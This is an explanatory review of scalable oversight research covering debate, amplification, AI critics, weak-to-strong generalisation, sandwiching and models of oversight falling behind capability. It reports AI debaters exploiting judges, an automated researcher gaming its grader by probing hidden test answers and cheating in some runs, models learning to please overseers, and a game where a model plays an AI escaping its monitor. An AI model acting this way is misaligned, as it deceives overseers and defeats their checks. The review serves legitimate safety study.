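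*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions before asking them to debate. The persuasive advantage it reports would favour honesty when a model's beliefs are true, but it would not protect against a model that is sincerely wrong. Training a model to win could also remove this advantage by teaching it to argue equally well for either side.

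Carro and colleagues report two 2026 studies that trained AI systems to debate. In one, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training produced less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than standard training with AI feedback. Irving compares a fixed judge to a fixed opponent in the board game Go, where a program that trains only against a weak player learns moves that beat that player but lose to anyone better.

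### Experiments that could not have found the problem

These results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Irving complains in his LessWrong comments that most experiments since Barnes's have been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that researchers have therefore done too little practical work on it.

The designs above show why. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to 300 words in total, which left little room to hide a flaw. They also used an existing model without training it to win debates, so training never pushed it to discover obfuscation as a strategy. Elasky and colleagues used problems whose answers a computer could check, and a critic could often refute a wrong program with a single failing input. Barnes's debaters, by contrast, were people looking for any way to win, and the problem appeared only after she had blocked easier ways to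 do so.

Tests on current models may miss failures that arise only in long debates. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, while people can keep going for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points. He doesn't expect a superintelligent system to have this limitation. A protocol could therefore pass every test on today's models and fail once models can sustain a long argument.

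A more informative experiment would start with arguments that contain a known flaw and confirm that a strong debater can't find it. Researchers could then compare protocols by how often the judge accepts these arguments and how often the judge rejects sound ones of the same length. They would also need to train the dishonest debater to win, since an untrained one might never find its best strategy. Irving hopes to see more experiments with human debaters and more datasets designed to expose obfuscation.

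### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They began by surveying their differences, and Yudkowsky proposed that they take turns stating a belief while the other held a hand high or low to show how much he disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky went first, saying he expected "superalignment", the alignment of superintelligent systems, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

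Two months earlier, Irving had told 80,000 Hours that nobody could prove, even for a simplified model of superintelligence, that the oversight methods now in use would work. He expected superintelligence within two or three years and thought that the time to slow down was now or already past. But he thinks research can show which methods will fail before anyone relies on them. His organisation, Resolution, looks for obstacles such as obfuscated arguments. For each one, it tries to find an algorithm that fails because of the obstacle and another that doesn't. It would show the difference with a proof or a small experiment, and AI companies could try the better algorithm on their own models.

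The two can therefore agree that today's debate protocols are unproven and still disagree about whether people will find and adopt a better one in time. Either a proof that every practical protocol lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw, or experiments in which trained debaters kept winning with obfuscated arguments under prover–estimator rules, would be strong evidence against Irving's hopes for debate. Neither result would show that alignment cannot be achieved, because Resolution is pursuing several other approaches.

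Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a successful theorem would not refute it. Better evidence against it would be an AI company abandoning a method that worked well on its current models because theory predicted it would fail on stronger ones. Irving himself expects this to be difficult. He thinks the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, perhaps two to ten times slower, and that companies in an all-out race would struggle to accept the delay and expense without some pressure from governments.

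## Can a weaker overseer train a stronger system?

In a debate, the judge still has to settle the last disputed point without help. Some other training methods use AI to help the overseer judge harder work. Weak-to-strong generalisation instead relies on a strong model learning to perform better than its overseer can teach it to.

Suppose a city official who isn't an engineer has one day to judge a 300-page report that recommends building a tram line instead of buying more buses. If developers trained a report-writing model on the official's unaided verdicts, the model would learn to write reports that look good after a day of skimming.

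### Splitting a question among helpers

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method called iterated amplification. For the tram report, each round would have three steps:

1. The official splits the question of whether the report is right into smaller ones, such as whether the cost estimate fits similar projects and which passengers would lose out.
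2. Copies of the current AI model answer the smaller questions, and the official combines their answers into a verdict.
3. Developers train the model to give that verdict directly, without splitting the question.

The improved model then becomes the helper, and the cycle repeats. At first the helpers answer at random, so the official has to work alone and can answer only easy questions, such as whether a table adds up. Once the model has learned to check tables, the official can leave them to the helpers and ask whether the whole budget is consistent. The official never has to read the full report, because each question can be split until it depends on a single fact.

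The helpers don't have to be efficient, because the combined answer of ten copies is worth imitating even if it is only 10% better than one copy's. If all goes well, the final model approximates the conclusions that an enormous team of copies of the official would reach.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computational puzzles, with a fixed program in place of the person. In one puzzle, a rule turns each number from 1 to 64 into another, and the model has to give the result of applying the rule many times. The program splits a question about 40 applications into two questions about 20, with the second starting from the answer to the first. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.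 But these puzzles split perfectly and, as Christiano and colleagues note, the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

### Splitting the evaluation

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which extends RLHF. In this method, the helpers help the official rate another model's work rather than answer the official's question themselves.

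Developers would first train models to do simple parts of the evaluation, such as checking arithmetic or comparing citations with their sources. The official would use these models to rate tram reports, and developers would use the ratings to train the report writer. The report writer could then help the official judge something harder, such as a regional transport plan. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

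The official's list of checks has to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks for flooding, a report that recommends running the tram through a flood plain can still get a high rating. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI system propose the list and another look for what it leaves out.

Amplification trains a model to imitate the answers the official gives with assistance. Recursive reward modelling instead trains the model to earn the official's approval, and the official has assistance when judging its work. A model trained for approval can find solutions the official would never have thought of, but it can also find ways to exploit the official's mistakes.

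### How errors build up

Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes in one round lead to larger ones in the next. Suppose each verdict requires five correct answers, and the helpers get each one right 98% of the time, independently. The official's verdict will be right 90% of the time. If the next model learns to match that accuracy and the official uses it to answer each part of a harder five-part question, the verdict will be right 60% of the time, and after one more round, 8% of the time.

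Errors can also shrink if the official takes a majority vote among three independent answers to each part. The first verdict will then be right 99.4% of the time and the next over 99.9%. The gain is smaller if the helpers are copies of one model, since they share weaknesses.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried splitting on documents much longer than the tram report. Their model summarised short sections of a novel, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People rated each summary only against the text the model had received at that step. Having them read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

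As a final test, two people read each of 40 new books and rated the full summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but the model's average was far below the human average. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single step, because they contained errors from every step.

One of these errors came from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model had only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater who had only that passage could easily have accepted this. Wu and colleagues also worry about themes built from many small hints, each too minor to get into a chapter summary. In the tram report, twenty slightly optimistic assumptions could be left out in the same way, even if together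 they make the line look affordable when it isn't.

### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic reads the work and lists what is wrong with it. For example, it might point out that the passenger forecast counts the same commuters twice, on pages 88 and 141. The official can check this in a few minutes, while finding it unaided could take a week.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who received a model's criticisms of an answer found more flaws than people working alone, and took only slightly longer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to record each one, so they knew what a good review should find. The model caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who typically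 had five years of experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. When human reviewers started from its comments and could edit or delete them, the pair caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The reviewers seldom added comments of their own, so they helped mostly by rejecting false alarms.

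*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test to judging a long report. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms made by human and AI reviewers of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. On a combined measure, a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made 8.8 on average, so having to leave out weaker points may have helped the AI's score.

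About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had noted. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, partly because they lost track of details across long papers and supplementary files. Two AI reviewers also overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two humans, so adding a second AI reviewer would probably help less than adding a second human.

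Kim and colleagues tested critics on papers whose authors were not trying to get past an AI reviewer, but training would push a model to try.

### A student that outperforms its teacher

Weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the overseer as weak as before. A large model may already have learned, in its earlier training, to distinguish sound tram reports from unsound ones. The overseer's flawed verdicts might then be enough to show the model that its task is to judge soundness, even if they can't teach it how.

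Nobody could test this in 2023 with a system smarter than people, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do, which they called the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

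PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%. The PGR is then (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would score 60%, for a PGR of 0.

The PGR doesn't measure how safe it is to rely on the student. The student in this example is wrong a quarter of the time, but a student with the same PGR would be wrong only 1% of the time if its teacher scored 98% and the ceiling were 100%.

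Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken millions of times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
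| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, but above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the chat data without the labels |

The poor result on the last task matters most because reward models perform that task in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

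Later research has studied when the student outperforms its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds implying that the teacher must be accurate and express the right amount of confidence, and that developers shouldn't train the student on the teacher's labels for too long. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) finds this improvement in tasks that require a series of actions, where training on the weaker model's attempts recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling's performance. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which of its labels are right, and trains the student only on those.

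### AI systems that search for better methods

In April 2026, AI systems found much better methods than human researchers had. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chat answers people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran their own experiments and shared findings on a forum. After five days and about $18,000, the best PGR was 0.97.

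One of Claude's simpler methods, which reached 0.75, ranks the teacher's labels by how well they fit the way the student represents the data, then keeps the best-fitting half. If the student represents two answers as very similar but the teacher labels only one of them good, one of the labels is probably wrong.

The gains only partly carried over. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best had 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too simple. Claude's methods also tended to exploit features specific to the models and data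 it had been given.

The experiment shows that AI can search quickly for training methods when someone can measure success. Claude could submit unlimited attempts to a server that held the correct answers, but people who oversee a system more capable than themselves have no such server.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. For all ten, the best methods also worked on a test that Claude had no access to and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, though each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after a trial. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because objective tests for them exist, and contrast them with problems like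 scalable oversight, where flawed human judgement could let an AI researcher's errors pass.

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was still no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Non-experts in the middle, experts at the end

A small model may not make the same kinds of mistakes as a person, so researchers also test oversight methods with people as the overseers. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for such tests in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the model, try to get reliable work out of it without expert help. Experts then check the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and doctors would grade the advice.

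Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with a model while they answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
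| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Expert humans (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The people and the model did better together than either did alone. But each test had only four participants, after the researchers excluded a fifth person who did better unaided than the model did. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a real overseer could not do. When their combined votes on the exam questions showed the highest possible confidence, 99%, they were right only 81% of the time.

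*Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage for simple oversight protocols in its own human studies. It suggests that earlier successes probably depended on people knowing things that the models didn't. If so, such protocols should become less effective as models learn those things.

Newer experimental designs use more realistic tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without software expertise guide a model as it writes the requirements for a new product, and an expert evaluates the document. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes having non-experts and AI agents work on research problems solved so recently that the model can't have learned the solutions in training.

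Sandwiching stops working once the model is better than every available expert. If the model makes a mistake that no expert can find, the experts will approve the answer and researchers will count it as a success. Results from easier tasks then help only if the oversight method works for the same reasons on harder ones.

Researchers can raise this limit by combining experts. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still know that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial answers. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and for each patient a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. Only a wrong answer from the model can match the ruled-out diagnosis, and it will do so a third of the time. If the model gives the ruled-out diagnosis for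 10% of patients, it must be wrong for about 30%. This works even if no single specialist could have diagnosed every patient, but someone still has to be able to rule out each wrong answer.

### Learning to please the grader

The main objection to all these methods is that a strong model may learn to predict what its overseer will approve instead of what is true. Suppose the official's verdicts on tram reports are right 90% of the time. A model that always gives the true verdict will agree with the official in 90% of the training examples, but a model that predicts the official's verdict can agree in all of them, so training favours the second model. Helpers and critics reduce the official's errors, but where errors remain, the model still gains by predicting what the official will accept.

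In experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models often copied some of their teachers' errors. A perfectly accurate student would agree with its teacher only as often as the teacher is right, but students trained simply on the teacher's labels often agreed noticeably more than that. When the student was much more capable than its teacher, its accuracy often improved at first and then fell as training continued. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find it.

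Approval can also be too low. In experiments in 2024, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On reading questions, evaluators often said they were unsure because the model's explanations were unconvincing. Training on their approval would have penalised some correct answers.

AI graders have weaknesses too. In 2026, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found that AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. Claude, acting as the researcher, gamed its grader more directly. On the coding task, for example, it ran the programs to see which were correct, bypassing both the teacher and the student. It also worked out some hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether its score rose. Wen, Qiu and colleagues caught and disqualified these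 tricks but had not predicted any of them. Chen and colleagues, who set stricter rules and had another AI monitor the work, found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

One reply is that the truth may be easier for strong models to learn than their teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, and that rewarding confidence reduced the copying further. But they warn that this may not hold for human overseers. Future models will probably have learned a lot about how people think, which could make a person's errors easier to imitate than a small model's.

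Another reply is to keep improving the grader. Leike and colleagues describe an agent that learned to exploit a fixed reward model in Atari games. Its predicted score rose while its real score collapsed. They recommend collecting human feedback throughout training so that people can correct such loopholes. Iacob and colleagues replace their AI reviewer at intervals, choosing each new one partly by its accuracy on a fixed set of examples with known answers. They also reward it for catching AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted. The resulting reviewer holds human and AI work to similar standards, but the fixed examples can only test for qualities that people already know how to judge.

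Developers can also plant errors in some cases so that they know the truth, as McAleese and colleagues did with code. A model that only predicts what the official would notice will lose points on a planted error that the official would have missed. This works as long as the model can't tell which errors are planted. McAleese and colleagues trained models to recognise code that people had tampered with, and found that small models struggled but larger ones steadily improved. A sufficiently capable model might therefore learn to report planted errors but not real ones.

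## How does oversight fare as the capability gap widens?

Most tests of oversight use one or a few pairs of an overseer and a stronger system. They can show that a method works at a particular capability gap, but because AI systems keep improving, it also matters how quickly the method gets worse as the gap grows. Engels and colleagues tried to measure this in 2025 by having AI models of different abilities play oversight games against each other. How wide the gap will become is a separate question that depends on how fast oversight improves compared with the systems it supervises.

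### Rating overseers like chess players

In each game, one model plays an overseer and another plays a system that tries to get past it. Every model plays both roles, and its results give it an Elo rating for each. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the system's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

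p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system wins 50% of games. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9%, and one rated 400 points higher wins about 91%.

Engels and colleagues measured general capability with each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point gap means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

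General capability doesn't always turn into skill at a particular game. A toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess, and two people who have mastered noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are. Engels and colleagues therefore modelled skill as flat up to some general rating g₁, then rising in a straight line, then flat again above a higher rating g₂. On the sloping part,

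skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

where E₁ is the skill of the weakest players and α is how much skill each extra point of general capability adds.

They checked this shape on a version of the game Nim. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the count to 16 can always win, because the opponent can then reach at most 20. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1. The models wrote programs that played against each other. Skill was flat among the weakest models, rose with general capability, and levelled off among models that had found the perfect strategy. The weaker models fitted the pattern less well, perhaps because Arena ratings partly reflect what people like in a chatbot.

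### Four oversight games

The main experiments used up to 14 models in four games:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to work out which of the six players is secretly working against them, and vote to remove suspects. The villagers are the overseers.
- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source text picks a side. The judge is the overseer.
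- **Backdoor Code.** The system alters a working program so that it gives a wrong answer on one chosen input. The overseer has to notice the tampering.
- **Wargames.** One model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides after five rounds whether the AI escaped.

| Game | Overseer's skill as general capability rises | System's skill as general capability rises | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 |
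|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the system's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

These rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is barely better than chance, since a judge who chose at random would win half of all debates. In the other three games, a random overseer would almost never win.

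The figures are also extrapolations. The models' Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond that range and assumed that skill never levels off, although it did in Nim.

The line for systems in Backdoor Code is steep because more capable models were better at producing a hidden flaw that worked. This is less alarming than it first seems, since among the flaws that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape notice. The line would probably flatten once nearly every attempt worked.

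### Crossing the gap in steps

Nested oversight divides the capability gap into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next model if it passes. Similarly, each improved model in iterated amplification becomes the next helper. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

Suppose the total gap is 400 points, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill in either role. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer by 400 points, so that an overseer would beat an equally capable system ten times in eleven. If people divide the gap into n equal steps and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

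p(n) = (1 + 10^(1/n − 1))^(−n)

If the game favours neither side, the exponent of 10 is 1/n instead.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Each step succeeds | All succeed | All succeed if the game favours neither side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% | 2% |

Dividing the capability gap into smaller steps makes each step easier to oversee, but each added step is another chance to fail. In a game that favours neither side, even an equally matched overseer loses half the time, so extra steps lower the chance that oversight succeeds. Nesting can therefore help only when the overseer already has an advantage.

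It also doesn't stop oversight from becoming less reliable as the gap widens. With the 400-point advantage, crossing a 2,000-point gap in ten steps of 200 points would work only 6% of the time, because every step has to succeed. The odds are better if overseers gain skill faster than systems do, as in Mafia, because their advantage then grows at each step.

A bigger advantage for the overseer makes success much more likely. If the game favoured the overseer by 800 points, two steps would have a 94% chance of crossing the 400-point gap. But if a company had to repeat this for every new generation of models, and one failure meant a permanent loss of control, its chance of still being in control would fall below half after 12 generations. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American safety standard for nuclear reactors that limits core damage to less than once in 10,000 years.

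### Overseers that fail together

Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that the steps fail independently. If each of two steps succeeds 76% of the time, both succeed 58% of the time if their failures are independent, 76% if they fail on exactly the same problems, and 52% if they never fail on the same problem. Shared weaknesses can therefore make a chain of steps more likely to succeed.

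But a failure in the chain may also go unnoticed. If a deceptive model passes the first step, it becomes the overseer at the second and might approve another deceptive model. The developers would then see two passes, even though the chain failed at the first step. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink.

Shared weaknesses always hurt when developers add a second checker to catch what the first one misses. Suppose one checker misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.5%. If the first checker also misses everything that the second one misses, both miss 5%, ten times as many. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

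both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors.

They tested 15 open-weight models on the same true and false claims, partly by using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different families. With a correlation of 0.26, the checkers in the example would both miss 2.2% of false claims, over four times the figure for independent errors. Choosing models from different families didn't help much. With this classifier, it reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another type the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

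Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. If both models accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is greater, each must be wrong about one of the claims. Depending on the test, such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. In the remaining cases, both models consistently chose the false claim over the true one, which looks the same as agreement on the truth.

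This problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases. Adding more judges doesn't fully compensate. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

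### How well the games represent real oversight

All the overseers in these games were AI models, so the results don't measure how people would do. The systems misbehaved because they were prompted to, and a system trained to evade oversight might be much better at it. The tampered programs were short, and people could often spot the flaw easily. Wargames tests whether a model can tell a convincing story about escaping, which is very different from escaping. A scientist called Anya Sharma, apparently a stock character from a chatbot website, appeared in 12% of the stories.

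Real overseers also face consequences that the games leave out. Backdoor Code, as Engels and colleagues describe it, has no penalty for flagging a sound program, so an overseer who flagged everything would always win. A company would soon stop listening to that overseer. On the other hand, a real reviewer could run extra tests or limit what a program can access, rather than rely on a single verdict.

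The capability scale itself is another problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. If so, a 400-point gap between two weak models may not be comparable to a 400-point gap between two strong ones, and a line fitted to weak models may predict little about strong ones.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. Debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues test part of the idea, and they suggest that a general capability gap is a poor predictor of how well oversight works. This supports rating models separately on each task, but makes it harder to predict those ratings from one general score.

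### A race between capability and oversight

Even a reliable curve would show only how oversight fares at each gap. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model how the gap might change if AI systems did all the research on both capability and oversight:

dA/dt = c A^(1−β) ((1 − θ)kA)^λ

dS/dt = c_S S^(1−β_S) (θkA)^(λ_S)

- A is the capability of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it grows.
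- S is oversight capability, which includes alignment, control and monitoring.
- kA is the total research effort, which grows in proportion to A because AI systems supply it.
- θ is the fixed share of this effort that goes to oversight.
- λ and λ_S are the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress.
- β and β_S describe how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
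- c and c_S are constants.

Li and colleagues model capability growth using estimates from a working paper by Chan and others, λ = 1.40 for the effect of research effort and β = 1.01 for how quickly ideas become harder to find. When capability doubles, research effort also doubles, which alone would make proportional growth 2.6 times as fast. But ideas also become harder to find, which roughly halves the growth rate. Overall, growth becomes about 1.3 times as fast, so each doubling takes about a quarter less time than the one before. Taken literally, the model implies that capability becomes infinite on a finite date, which Chan and colleagues interpret as the point where the model breaks down.

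In the long run, oversight falls ever further behind if λ_S − β_S is smaller than λ − β, which is 0.39, and pulls ahead if it is larger, whatever fixed share of the effort it gets. The share determines the final ratio S/A only if the two differences are equal.

Suppose oversight research has slightly lower returns, with λ_S = 1.2 and β_S = 1.01. Each tenfold increase in capability then eventually reduces S/A by 37%. Raising oversight's share from 10% to 20% would multiply the ratio by about 2.7 at any given level of capability, but the ratio would return to its original value once capability had grown another 150-fold. A larger share therefore delays the fall in S/A to any given level, which could be very valuable, but the ratio still declines in the long run.

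Slowing capability growth may not be enough either. In another example, the share of effort going to oversight rises towards 100%, so capability grows at a steady exponential rate and never explodes. Oversight still falls behind because its returns are low (λ_S = 1 and β_S = 2).

Nobody knows the real values of λ_S and β_S, and Li and colleagues suggest measuring them. They also caution that they are assuming S/A measures whether oversight is adequate. That assumption is clearly wrong for some jobs. For example, a program that checks formal proofs doesn't have to improve when AI gets better at writing them.

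Lewis's objection about units applies here too. Suppose capability doubles every year and oversight grows 1.5-fold, so the ratio of oversight to capability falls by a quarter each year. If someone squared the oversight scores before reporting them, oversight would grow 2.25-fold and the ratio would rise. People can't use the model to tell whether oversight is keeping pace until they agree on a scale.

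*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring the effort needed to keep a particular risk at a fixed level as models grow. If this effort is proportional to N^α, where N is the model's size, an α below 1 means the effort grows more slowly than the model. For small text classifiers, the computing power needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew as N^0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. In language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting expressed risky attitudes. For flattery, α was between 0.8 and 0.9, too uncertain to classify.

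Those results are fairly encouraging, but Canale also proves that small models can make the exponent look too low. Suppose one risk takes 100 × N^0.5 units of effort and another takes N^1.2. As N goes from 1 to 10, the first risk takes most of the effort, so the total grows roughly as N^0.5. Between a million and ten million, the total grows as N^1.2. Canale makes no claim about which pattern holds for the most capable current systems.

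### How fast capability is growing

The best-known measure of capability growth comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports that the leading models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is a 3.3-fold increase per year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would be an eightfold increase per year.

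The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that a plausible error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It added longer tasks in November, in an update whose full title includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

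Growth may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

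Other measures show the same pattern. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, scoring above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months.

These figures are consistent with the accelerating growth in the race model, but they don't confirm its exponents. A time horizon isn't the same quantity as A, and faster progress could also come from more computing power, which the model leaves out.

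### Do AI overseers improve at the same rate?

If AI systems do the overseeing, overseers should improve as models do. In the four games, the overseers' skill rose with general capability, and in three of them it rose faster than the skill of the systems they oversaw.

However, the overseer will often be an older model, because developers haven't yet established that they can trust the newest one. If the overseer is always six months behind and time horizons double every seven months, the newest model's horizon is 1.8 times the overseer's. If they double every four months, it is 2.8 times as long. The ratio stays constant if the doubling time does, but it grows when progress speeds up, even though the delay is still six months.

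Few studies have directly measured how fast AI overseers improve. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR set out to find scaling laws for automated monitors, which are AI systems that watch other AI systems for misbehaviour. Such laws could show, for example, whether the longest task a monitor can reliably check is growing as fast as the longest task an agent can complete.

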